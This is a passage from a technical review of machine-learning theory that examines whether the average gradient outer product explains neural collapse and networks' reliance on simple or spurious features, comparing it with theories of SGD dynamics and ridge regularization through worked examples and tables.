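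The same example shows why the AGOP can't determine the weights by itself. Adding a third unit that computes the positive part of x₁ + x₂, with an output weight of zero, leaves the function and its AGOP unchanged. But the weight Gram matrix now has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, which makes it exactly proportional to the AGOP. The AGOP at the network's input depends only on the function and the data, and many different weights can produce the same function. Any link between the AGOP and the weights therefore needs a rule for choosing among those weights, such as weight decay, which would remove the third unit.

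### Before training has converged

In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the FACT matrix and the weights was low for most of training, then rose sharply to nearly perfect at the end. Boix-Adsera and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect an earlier match and call this a potential limitation. The AGOP resembles the weights much sooner, so stationarity can't be the whole reason for the ansatz. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala traced the early resemblance to gradient descent's updates. *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks* (Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) offers another theory of the weight Gram matrix.

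FACT also requires weight decay because its formula divides by λ, so it probably doesn't apply to the collapsed networks that Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues trained. The AGOP requires only a differentiable predictor and some data. The FACT version of the recursive feature machine was also less stable than the AGOP version. On modular arithmetic, it often failed to converge unless each update was averaged with the previous matrix, and on sparse parities it had to stop early.

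However, a falling loss doesn't necessarily bring the weights and the AGOP closer together. In *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Nyström (2026) tested a weaker condition than the ansatz, namely that the AGOP and WᵀW have the same eigenvectors. This holds exactly when their commutator, AGOP · WᵀW − WᵀW · AGOP, is zero. Nyström trained small ReLU networks on regression tasks without weight decay. In networks with four hidden layers, the loss fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent of its initial value, but a normalized measure of the commutator rose from 0.013 to 0.020 in the first layer and hardly changed in the others.

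A small commutator can also hide disagreement inside the layer. With AGOP = WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the gradients at the layer's output, the commutator equals

Wᵀ(K · WWᵀ − WWᵀ · K)W.

The outer factors Wᵀ and W shrink any mismatch that involves directions with small singular values, even though those directions matter for collapse.

### What a by-product would mean for collapse and low rank

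If the ansatz is only a by-product of training and weight decay, the explanation for collapse and low rank must lie in the loss, the penalty and the training updates.

Such a reason exists for low rank. Zangrando and colleagues derived their bound on the rank of the weights from the same stationarity condition as FACT. The AGOP's rank never exceeds that of the weights, so low-rank weights guarantee a low-rank AGOP.

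In the last layer, weight decay can remove directions without using input gradients. Every gradient update to W is a combination of terms qᵢhᵢᵀ, so only weight decay can change how W acts on directions orthogonal to all the features. Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026), in *Flag Varieties*, proved that with the squared loss and fixed features, the part of W acting on those directions shrinks like e^(−λt). With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it falls to 37 per cent of its initial size after 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. They left an experimental test of this rate to future work.

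FACT doesn't imply neural collapse, because it also holds at critical points where the classes have not collapsed. Explaining collapse requires the stronger results about optimal solutions, most of which treat the features as free variables. In Deep RFM, multiplying by the root of the AGOP is enough to collapse the classes. A trained layer could work in nearly the same way even if the AGOP played no part in producing its weights.

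### Separating cause from correlate

Experiments on linear networks can't distinguish the AGOP explanation from the regularization explanation, because both predict the same weights. A better test would change a nonlinear network's weights without changing its function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number preserves the output for every input, as well as the AGOP at the input of that layer. However, this rescaling changes the layer's weight Gram matrix and the collapse of its features.

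Suppose a layer has two units. Class A has the features (1, 0) and (1, 1), and class B has (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first unit separates the classes and the second varies within them, so the NC1 ratio is 1. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 lowers the ratio to 0.01, although the network computes the same function. The degree of collapse in a hidden layer therefore depends on the scale of its units as well as on the function, and the AGOP at the layer's input doesn't determine that scale.

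In ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent in very small steps preserves the difference between the squared sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2λt). One could therefore rescale the units of a partly trained classifier so that its weights no longer resemble the average gradient outer product (AGOP), then continue training with and without weight decay. If the resemblance and the collapse recover only with weight decay, regularization is the likelier cause of both. If they also recover without it, something else in training must move the weights towards the AGOP. The rescaling would have to happen while the loss is still well above zero, because otherwise the network without weight decay would barely change.

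In a related experiment, Nyström doubled one layer's initial weights and halved the next layer's, which left the network's initial function unchanged. By the time the loss had fallen to 0.1 per cent of its initial value, one measure of the mismatch between the weights and the gradients inside the layer had grown about 24 per cent more in the rescaled networks than in the originals (95 per cent interval: 8 to 44 per cent). So the scale of the weights can affect alignment even when the initial function is the same. Nyström cautions that the rescaling also changes the gradient updates, so the effect may not come from the imbalance alone. These networks performed regression without weight decay, and nobody appears to have run the same test on a classifier and measured its collapse.

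## Can it explain simplicity bias and spurious features?

If each layer amplifies the directions that change the output most, it may also amplify features that have little to do with what the label means. Image classifiers have used fingers to recognize adhesive bandages, for example, and a surgeon's ink marks to predict skin cancer. Such spurious features correlate with the label in the training data but don't cause it. Networks also show simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the simplest of several predictive features. In their 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues argued that the neural feature ansatz implies both simplicity bias and reliance on spurious features.

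### The argument

Their reasoning has three steps:

1. If a simple feature correlates strongly with the label, perturbing it changes a trained network's output more than perturbing other features, often including those that cause the label.
2. The feature therefore dominates the AGOP.
3. By the ansatz, the layer's weights amplify the directions that dominate the AGOP, so training reinforces the feature.

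The first step is the weakest. If two features both predict every training label, they correlate equally well with the labels, and a network could use either or both. The AGOP of the trained network shows which features the network uses, but not why training favoured them. The definition of the AGOP also doesn't include any measure of simplicity.

### Three early experiments

Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrated the argument with three fully connected networks. For the first, they joined each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to an MNIST digit, so that either half of the picture was enough to identify the class. The largest entries on the diagonal of the first layer's weight Gram matrix corresponded mainly to the digit's pixels. The correlation between this matrix and the AGOP was 0.85.

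The task comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which tested reliance more directly by randomizing one feature at a time. In one of its artificial datasets, a single simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Randomizing the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the complex ones had no effect. This test doesn't depend on gradients, so it can show whether a gradient map is right.

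In the second experiment, the network had to distinguish trucks from planes in 1,000 photographs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had added a star to the upper left corner of each photograph, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star fitted in a 7 × 8 pixel box, 0.6 per cent of the picture, but both the weight Gram matrix and the AGOP had their large entries there.

The third experiment used real photographs without an added feature. A network trained on 40,000 faces from CelebA detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy, and its AGOP was largest around the eyes. When the researchers gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.22 points, to about 64 per cent. The network presumably used eye make-up, which often accompanies lipstick.

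This is good evidence that the network relied on the eye region, although the comparison somewhat favours the AGOP. The researchers used the AGOP to choose which pixels around the eyes to replace, so they replaced the ones the network was most sensitive to. Replacing a region of the same size elsewhere on the face would show how much of the drop came from the size of the replacement. The network was also tiny. The paper's methods section describes two hidden layers of five units, but a figure caption says there were five hidden layers.

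### Two features that always predict the label

A small calculation, not taken from any paper, shows what AGOP reweighting can and can't add to an initial preference for one feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let every training input be (2y, y). Both features are linear and predict the label perfectly, but the first is twice as large as the second.

The smallest linear predictor that fits the labels has coefficients (0.4, 0.2), so the larger feature contributes 0.8 of the output and the smaller one contributes 0.2. This preference for the larger feature comes from minimizing the squared coefficients and doesn't depend on computing an AGOP. If we rescaled the inputs so that both features had size 1, the coefficients would be (0.5, 0.5) and the preference would disappear.

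In the linear recursive feature machine that Radhakrishnan and colleagues analysed, reweighting by any positive power of the full AGOP preserves the direction (2, 1), so the next fit is again (0.4, 0.2). Repeating the procedure never increases the larger feature's coefficient.

The result changes if we keep only the diagonal of the AGOP, as in the version for sparse regression. With α = 1/4, the ratio of the two coefficients doubles in every round. The last two columns give the output for an example with label +1 if the larger feature is absent or has the wrong sign:

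| | Coefficients | Larger feature absent | Larger feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 update | (0.444, 0.111) | 0.111 | −0.778 |
| 2 updates | (0.471, 0.059) | 0.059 | −0.882 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0) | 0 | −1 |

Reweighting makes the predictor fragile when the larger feature is missing, because the small correct output eventually vanishes. If the larger feature is reversed instead, the first fit is already wrong, and reweighting pushes the output further in the wrong direction.

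Amplification in this example needs an initial advantage and a preferred set of coordinates. If both features have the same size, swapping them leaves the data unchanged, so the two coefficients stay equal in every round. Something similar happens in nonlinear recursive feature machines. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained these machines to add two numbers modulo 61 on all pairs except those of the form (a, a). Swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves this training set unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy on the omitted pairs was 0 per cent. Removing one random training example broke the symmetry and raised accuracy to 98 per cent, but removing examples in mirrored pairs didn't help. The task had no spurious features, but here too repeated reweighting did not create an asymmetry that the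 data lacked.

### A spurious feature that is sometimes wrong

Most real spurious features are imperfect. Suppose that the larger feature has the right sign in only 95 per cent of examples, while the smaller one is always right. An exact linear fit would then have to ignore the larger feature, since only the coefficients (0, 1) fit both the typical examples and the exceptions. With the ridge objective that Cheng and colleagues used, the predictor can get the exceptions partly wrong. Diagonal reweighting with α = 1/4 and unlimited data then gives these coefficients for two strengths λ of the penalty, with the spurious feature first:

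| | First fit | 1 update | 2 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | (0.142, 0.677) | (0.123, 0.678) | (0.116, 0.689) | (0.105, 0.711) |
| λ = 0.5 | (0.256, 0.359) | (0.228, 0.246) | (0.235, 0.190) | (0.325, 0) |

With the weaker penalty, reweighting reduces the reliance on the spurious feature. With the stronger penalty, it eliminates the reliable feature.

The second row also shows that the feature with the largest AGOP entry doesn't always survive, contrary to a simple reading of the 2022 argument. After the first fit, the diagonal entry of the AGOP is 0.129 for the reliable feature and 0.066 for the spurious one, yet the reliable feature disappears. This happens because, with α = 1/4, the limit penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients, and the spurious feature, which is larger, produces twice as much output per unit of coefficient. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional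 Regression* covers the role of regularization more generally.

That 2025 paper also defines reliance on the spurious feature without using gradients. It replaces the causal feature with an independent draw and measures whether the output still varies with the original label. If the model ignores the spurious feature, the output no longer varies with that label.

### Where the first preference comes from

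In a recursive feature machine, the initial advantage must come from the kernel, the data and the ridge penalty. The first kernel fit can favour simple features, because with few examples it mainly detects the target's low-degree terms. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the target was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs had 200 coordinates. About 24 examples were enough for the gradients to single out the three relevant coordinates, although the predictor still had a large error with 40,000 examples. If x₁ and the product x₂x₃x₄ both matched every training label, a first kernel fit would probably favour x₁. Their theory doesn't cover this case, because it assumes independent coordinates.

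Later rounds can still use simple features to find more complex ones, as they did with the target that included x₁x₂x₃x₄, but only if the simple features leave part of the target unexplained. A spurious feature that predicts every training label leaves no error for later rounds to reduce by finding other features.

### Features with consistent gradients

In nonlinear models, the AGOP itself can favour some simple features, for a reason that the linear example leaves out. Suppose that the gradient at each training example is c + v, where c is the same for every example and v varies and averages to zero. The AGOP is then

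ccᵀ + (the average of vvᵀ).

Let v have the same length as c in every example, but be spread evenly over 100 directions perpendicular to c. The AGOP then has eigenvalue ‖c‖² along c and ‖c‖²/100 along each of the other directions. Both parts matter equally for any single example, but reweighting by the AGOP weights the constant part 100 times as heavily.

A star in a fixed corner contributes to c because it affects the same pixels in the same way in every picture, whereas the outline of a plane contributes mostly to v because it falls on different pixels in each one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't make this argument, but it supports theirs. The argument applies to features whose effect is the same across examples, which is only one meaning of "simple".

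They also ran a version of the star task that fits this account. The dataset had 500 planes but only 53 trucks, and the star again identified the class. A recursive feature machine classified every training image correctly from the start, but its test accuracy was at first only 55.8 per cent. The star changed at most 112 of the 27,648 numbers in a picture, so it had little effect on the similarities an ordinary kernel computes. As the machine reweighted the pixels, the star came to dominate and test accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

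Only the weighting matrix changes between rounds, so in this algorithm AGOP reweighting caused the greater reliance on the star. The researchers updated only the diagonal of the matrix, which gives individual pixels the special role that coordinates had in the two-feature example. They counted the result as an improvement because the test images contained the same star. On images without the star, the change could have lowered accuracy.

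An ordinary network behaved similarly. Its test accuracy was about 80 per cent when its accuracy on the training images reached nearly 100 per cent. With further training, the star's pixels gained weight and test accuracy rose to 99.38 per cent. As one would expect if amplification takes time, the network evidently didn't rely on the star alone at first. But training changed all its weights at once, so this run can't separate the AGOP's effect from that of the gradient updates.

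### Does the AGOP detect spurious features?

Detecting that a model relies on a spurious feature is a more modest goal than explaining why it does. *xRFM* (2025) applies recursive feature machines to tabular data and presents them as a useful tool for finding the variables that matter for prediction. A variable can matter for prediction without causing the label, so a person still has to judge which of the detected features are spurious.

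*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) describes the closest recent test on images. The test used artificial 8 × 8 images in which a four-pixel shape determined the class, so the correct pixels were known. The scores below measure the overlap between each method's map and those pixels. The global map is the diagonal of the AGOP, and the weighted map combines it with each image's gradient. Integrated gradients, an established method, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

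| Task | AGOP, global | AGOP, weighted | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brighter than background | 0.235 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Shape multiplies background | 0.337 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

The global AGOP map worked when the shape stayed in one place but was barely better than chance when it moved. All three of the 2022 examples also had the feature in a roughly fixed place: one half of the picture, one corner, or the eyes of an aligned face. An ink mark or a finger can appear anywhere, so the diagonal of the input AGOP could easily miss it. The AGOP of a deeper layer might do better if that layer responds to the object wherever it appears, but Katakam tested only the input AGOP.

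All the methods had trouble with an exclusive-or task, in which the class depends on a combination of pixels. Katakam attributes this to gradients cancelling on average, but that can't explain why the global map failed, because the diagonal of the AGOP averages squared gradients, which don't cancel. The global map's highest pixel still lay on the shape in about half the images, compared with 5 per cent for a random map. The overlap scores for this task are harder to interpret because some are negative, which an ordinary overlap score can't be.

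In a test on more realistic rendered scenes, a ResNet-18 classified each scene by whether most objects were metal or rubber. The global AGOP map scored 0.149, only slightly better than a random map's 0.130. Katakam reports that it beat integrated gradients by 37 per cent, but integrated gradients scored 0.109, which is worse than random. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, did better than the AGOP at 0.179.

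Katakam also included images with a spurious, class-specific background. The network was only about 50 per cent accurate on them, and every method's map was close to random, so this condition doesn't show whether the AGOP would reveal a background that a network had learned to use.

Even when the AGOP covers the right features, its entries don't measure how much each one contributes to the output. In the example with the imperfect feature and λ = 0.5, the spurious feature had the smaller AGOP entry after the first fit, but it contributed 0.51 to the size of the output, compared with 0.36 from the reliable feature. This can happen because the AGOP measures the effect of a small change of fixed size, while features differ in how much they vary. The AGOP also averages over the data, so it can miss a feature that matters a lot for rare inputs, as in the counterexample by Boix-Adsera and colleagues.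 Replacing or randomizing a feature, as in the lipstick experiment, measures its contribution more directly.

### Does the AGOP cause the reliance?

The star experiment shows that AGOP reweighting can increase a recursive feature machine's reliance on a spurious feature. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker. A recursive feature machine trained to detect lipstick lost 39.06 points of accuracy when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the eyes, and 6.02 when they replaced the lips. This resembles the network's result, but the AGOP may not be the cause, because the eyes may be the easiest evidence for any method to use. Running the same test on an ordinary kernel predictor would show how much of the reliance occurs without reweighting.

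Their experiments with pruned images have a related problem. In six face-classification tasks, they kept only the 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of pixels with the largest AGOP entries and retrained the machine. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.8 points, so those pixels contained enough information to classify the faces. But the test faces came from the same collection as the training faces, so a spurious feature would have been just as useful on them as a causal one.

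One could also try to reduce reliance on spurious features by changing the gradients during training. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) evaluates methods that train a model to base its predictions on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. The benchmark adds artificial shortcuts to the training data, then tests the models on images where the shortcuts no longer match the labels. Objectives that constrained the model's attributions (maps of which parts of the input influence a prediction) gave weaker and less consistent gains than training on modified images. If sensitivity to the shortcut were the main cause of the reliance, one might have expected these constraints to work better. This is only indirect evidence, though, because the benchmark didn't involve the AGOP.

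As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes the AGOP's role in ordinary networks and measures their reliance on a spurious feature. Recursive feature machines would be the easiest place to start because their weighting matrix is explicit. After the first fit, one could reset the spurious feature's entries to their starting values every round, then compare the result with a machine that updates them normally and a kernel that never reweights its inputs. Testing all three on images with the spurious feature randomized would separate the reliance present in the first fit from the reliance that reweighting adds. For networks, one could penalize the AGOP along the spurious direction during training and use an equally strong penalty along an unrelated direction as a control.

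## Do theories of training and regularization explain spurious features better?

The AGOP argument doesn't explain why a network first comes to depend on a simple feature. According to theories of training, gradient descent learns some features much faster than others, and once a fast feature classifies most examples correctly, little error remains to learn the rest from. Theories of regularization attribute the dependence to a penalty on the weights that is smaller for some features than for others.

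### Features without a linear correlation

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Its theorem concerns data with two coordinates that each determine the label. The "linear" coordinate is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The "slab" coordinate is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other. The remaining coordinates are noise.

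After a constant number of gradient steps, a network with one hidden layer classifies new examples almost perfectly and relies almost entirely on the linear coordinate. Its weights on the slab coordinate hardly move from their initial values. This happens even if the classes lie much further apart along the slab coordinate.

This is because early gradient steps change a weight roughly in proportion to the average product of its coordinate and the label. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, because the slab's two outer values cancel.

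The theorem doesn't involve weight decay, and in experiments the preference persisted with weight decay or dropout. It also persisted when the linear feature was less reliable. On one dataset, the linear feature could predict 95 per cent of the labels and each slab feature all of them, but the networks still used only the linear one. They reached about 95 per cent accuracy on test data but 98 to almost 100 per cent on training data, so they had presumably memorized many of the exceptions. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. Networks also failed to use the complex features when they were combined in ensembles or trained adversarially, on inputs altered to mislead them.

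Later work described simplicity in terms closer to the AGOP. Depen Morwani and colleagues called a network with one hidden layer simple if projecting its inputs onto a few directions hardly changes its output. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* notes that Morwani and colleagues' analysis focuses on data with independent features. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that deeper networks tend towards solutions of lower effective rank, which is consistent with how depth changes the singular-value penalty. But low rank can't explain the choice between the two coordinates above, because a network that used only the slab coordinate would also depend on a single direction.

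### A shortcut that hides an XOR rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed proof that training favours a shortcut. Inputs have d coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive or (XOR) rule y = −x₁x₂, so it is 1 when the first two coordinates differ. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the rest (the minority). The other coordinates are random.

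A two-layer ReLU network learns this task by SGD on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. Near the start, a hidden unit's incoming weights change in proportion to the average of yx over all examples, counting those that don't activate the unit as zero. For the shortcut, yx₃ averages 1 − 2λ and about half the examples activate the unit, so the result is (1 − 2λ)/2. For the first coordinate, yx₁ equals −x₂, which averages to zero unless the unit already responds to x₂. Random initial weights make it respond slightly, so the average is typically about 0.4/√d in size. If d = 100 and λ = 0.1, the values are 0.4 for the shortcut and 0.04 for x₁.

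The proof follows training through three stages. Up to constant factors, with learning rate η and initial weights of size θ, they proceed as follows:

1. For √(log d/d)/η steps, each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its outgoing weight.
2. For (log log d)/η steps, the shortcut grows exponentially until it determines nearly all predictions. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but from a much smaller start.
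3. For the remaining (log d/log log d + log(1/θ))/η steps, the shortcut grows more slowly and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

As d increases, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100 per cent on the majority and 0 per cent on the minority. Margalit Glasgow had proved that, without a shortcut, the same kind of network can learn XOR from about d examples times a power of log d. With moderately small initial weights, LaBonte and Muthukumar's result holds at that sample size, apart from logarithmic factors. With much smaller initial weights, their proof requires batches that grow as a power of d, so the network may train on far more data than XOR alone would require and still fail to learn it.

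The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority becomes a vanishing share of the data. It also covers only about as many steps as learning XOR alone would take, which leaves open whether the network would eventually learn the rule.

### When exceptions remain

If λ stays constant, the shortcut probably doesn't dominate permanently. The logistic loss weights each example by how wrong the prediction is, so as the network comes to rely on the shortcut, majority examples receive little weight and minority examples receive a lot. The shortcut stops growing when the gradients from the two groups cancel. For λ = 0.1, this happens when majority examples have weight 0.1 and minority examples have weight 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. But the XOR rule is correct for both groups, so their gradients for it add up and it keeps growing.

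LaBonte and Muthukumar worked this out for an idealized network with one unit. The XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ) until it overtakes the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an initial XOR weight of 0.001, their formula gives:

| Minority share λ | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 1,700 |
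| 0.001 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

These counts start when the shortcut has reached its balance point. In simulations of the full network with d = 100, several units began to learn XOR around step 500 if λ was large enough, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut, which the network never completely unlearned. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and there is still no proof for many units.

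This recovery seems to conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which networks kept using a linear feature that was wrong 5 per cent of the time. One difference is that those networks saw the same training examples repeatedly and could memorize the exceptions. A network that sees each example only once can't reduce its error by memorizing exceptions.

### How strong must the correlation be?

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a simple condition for a spurious feature to lead early in training. In this condition, α is the majority's share of the training data, which equals 1 − λ above and is unrelated to the exponent in recursive feature machines. The core feature, which determines the label, has strength β_c, and the spurious feature has strength β_s. These strengths describe how much training on one example changes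 the output for other examples through each feature.

At the start, the core feature's contribution to the output grows at rate β_c/2 and the spurious feature's at rate β_s(2α − 1)/2. The factor 2α − 1 appears because each minority example cancels the effect of one majority example. The spurious feature therefore leads if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The table shows how strong it has to be, and how fast the margins change if β_c = 1 and β_s = 3. A negative number means the network is becoming more wrong about that group.

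| Majority share α | β_s/β_c needed | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | above 1.11 | +1.85 | −0.85 |
| 0.75 | above 2 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | above 5 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | impossible | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The derivation assumes that the network processes the two features with separate sets of weights and that its kernel stays fixed during training. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave the strengths undefined, so no one can use the condition to make predictions about a real dataset without first measuring them. They show the expected pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. For land birds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

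The condition applies only to the beginning of training. Under the same equations, the core contribution keeps growing later in training as long as any error remains, while the spurious contribution levels off when the two groups balance. The model therefore ends up classifying minority examples correctly, as in the simulations with constant λ.

### Ridge penalties and feature variance

Regularization can make a model rely on a spurious feature even when the model doesn't learn features in any order. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves this for ridge regression, where a single formula gives the solution. In its setup, the labels depend linearly on the core features, and the spurious features correlate with the core features. The paper measures reliance as the covariance between the original label and the model's output after the core features are redrawn.

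Without a penalty, and with more examples than coordinates, this reliance is zero on average. With a penalty and high-dimensional Gaussian data, it is close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ,

where θ holds the true coefficients, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty τ is larger than the chosen penalty λ when data are limited and approaches λ as the number of examples grows. For one core feature of variance 1 and one spurious feature of variance v, with correlation ρ between them, the formula becomes

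τρ²v / [(1 + τ)(v + τ) − ρ²v].

With ρ = 0.9, it gives these values:

| Effective penalty τ | Reliance, v = 1 | Reliance, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

A moderate penalty favours using both of two correlated features, because two medium coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, including the part due to the spurious feature. As in the earlier two-feature example, keeping the coefficients small also favours the feature with the larger variance. With many features, the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features' covariance matrix takes the place of v, and the paper treats it as a measure of their simplicity. When the researchers evened out the variance of the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, the model relied less on the background.

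The paper proves that, with enough examples and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature, and relies on it more as the penalty increases. A model whose penalty is chosen by validation accuracy will therefore rely on the spurious feature to some extent if the validation data contain the same correlation.

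Removing the penalty doesn't always help. In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks still relied on the spurious feature with almost no weight decay. A related model with p random hidden units, of which only the output weights are trainable, suggests why. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, the model behaves like linear ridge regression with penalty

(D/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + Dλ/(μ₁²p),

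where D is the number of input coordinates, and μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. The first term remains when λ is zero. With 800 coordinates, 2,000 examples and the tanh activation, it is about 0.05, and the model relies on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear activation, it is about 0.005 and the reliance almost disappears.

The nonlinearity of Deep RFM's kernel acts as a similar hidden ridge penalty, so its first predictor could rely on a spurious feature for the same reason, before any AGOP reweighting. However, the regression analysis can't explain why a network prefers a linear shortcut to XOR, since a linear model can't represent XOR.

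### Finding features directly from the labels

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory that, like Deep RFM, alternates between selecting directions and applying a random nonlinear map. It needs no fitted predictor. For a layer with input features h and labels y that average to zero, it computes

m = the average of yh, and Q = the average of yhhᵀ.

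It then keeps only the direction m and the eigenvectors of Q with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The method approximates the early steps of gradient descent when all the weights start small and those in later layers start much smaller. On a CIFAR-10 task that separates animals from vehicles, it matched or beat gradient descent early in training and when data were scarce.

Dandi and colleagues also compare their method with recursive feature machines. If the target is a quadratic function of a few directions in d-dimensional Gaussian data, Q reveals those directions from somewhat more than d log d examples. Kernel ridge regression needs about d² examples to learn the target. With far fewer examples, the relevant directions account for a vanishing share of its AGOP. For d = 1,000, d log d is about 7,000 and d² is one million, ignoring constants.

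This comparison probably overstates the AGOP's disadvantage. A direction can have the largest eigenvalue and still account for a small share of the total if there are many weak directions. With a very strong ridge penalty, the AGOP of the kernel predictor in this example has the same eigenvectors as Q. Dandi and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to discarding the weak directions, and a recursive feature machine could also discard them.

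The two methods can treat a shortcut differently, as the XOR task shows. On LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, m points along x₃ with length 1 − 2λ. With unlimited data, the only non-zero entries of Q are −1 for the pair x₁ and x₂, so its leading eigenvectors are the two directions that XOR requires. Low-degree filtering finds the shortcut and the XOR rule at the same time, and a stronger shortcut doesn't weaken the XOR signal.

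The shortcut weakens the signal only if the layer learns from the errors that remain after fitting x₃. Replacing y with y − (1 − 2λ)x₃ in the formula for Q shrinks the XOR entry from 1 to 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 for λ = 0.1 and 0.04 for λ = 0.01. The shortcut thus seems to crowd out the more complex feature because both reduce the same error.

A recursive feature machine should behave differently again. With few examples, its first kernel fit would mainly detect x₃, and reweighting would strengthen x₃'s influence. With many more than d² examples and little regularization, the kernel could fit −x₁x₂ directly. Its predictor would then not depend on x₃, and reweighting by the AGOP would remove it.

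### Comparing the accounts

| Account | What the model learns first | Why other features lose out | Prediction before training? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP reweighting | whatever the first fit uses | small weights make them costlier to use | yes for a recursive feature machine; a network's own AGOP requires the network | limit the feature's entries in the weighting matrix |
| SGD on XOR | the linear feature | few errors remain | yes, for this data model | more minority examples |
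| Spiked model | the feature with the faster initial growth | they start more slowly, but can catch up | only with known strengths | select training examples |
| Ridge regression | no order | they need larger coefficients | yes, from covariances and penalty | reduce the penalty or even out variances |
| Low-degree filtering | strong linear and quadratic correlations | they don't, unless layers learn from errors | yes, from inputs and labels | none specific to spurious features |

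The theories of training explain the initial preference for spurious features better than the AGOP does, because they derive it from the data and the update rule. The AGOP could still matter afterwards, as it did when reweighting strengthened the star in a recursive feature machine.

Weight decay also favours the shortcut in the XOR task, but only slightly. Two ReLU units can output x₃ if the products of their incoming and outgoing weights add up to 2. The standard four-unit solution for XOR needs a total of 2√2, or about 2.83, which is 41 per cent more. The shortcut's first gradient, however, is about ten times as large as XOR's when d = 100. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to determine which feature the network learns first, though it could affect how long the shortcut lasts, especially if fitting a few exceptions would increase the weight penalty by more than it reduced the loss.

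The remedies that follow from the training theories have some support. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis implies that the first run must last until the shortcut dominates, or its errors won't identify the minority. *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains only the last layer, which can work if the network has learned the core feature in separate units, as in the simulations with constant λ.

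Fazla and Hashemi train one model to exaggerate the spurious feature and another to learn what the first misses, then use both models' losses to choose training examples. They report that training an ordinary network on the chosen 10 per cent of the Waterbirds data improved accuracy on the worst-classified group by 11.33 per cent. These successes don't rule out a role for the AGOP, because changing the data also changes the AGOP.

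### A test on a single task

These papers use different tasks and measurements, so their results don't show how much each cause contributes. The XOR task would allow a direct comparison because the correct rule, the shortcut and the expected order of learning are known. One could train the same two-layer network at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, varying the strength of weight decay and the size of the initial weights. Half the runs would use new examples at every step and half would reuse a fixed training set, to test whether memorizing exceptions makes the shortcut last.

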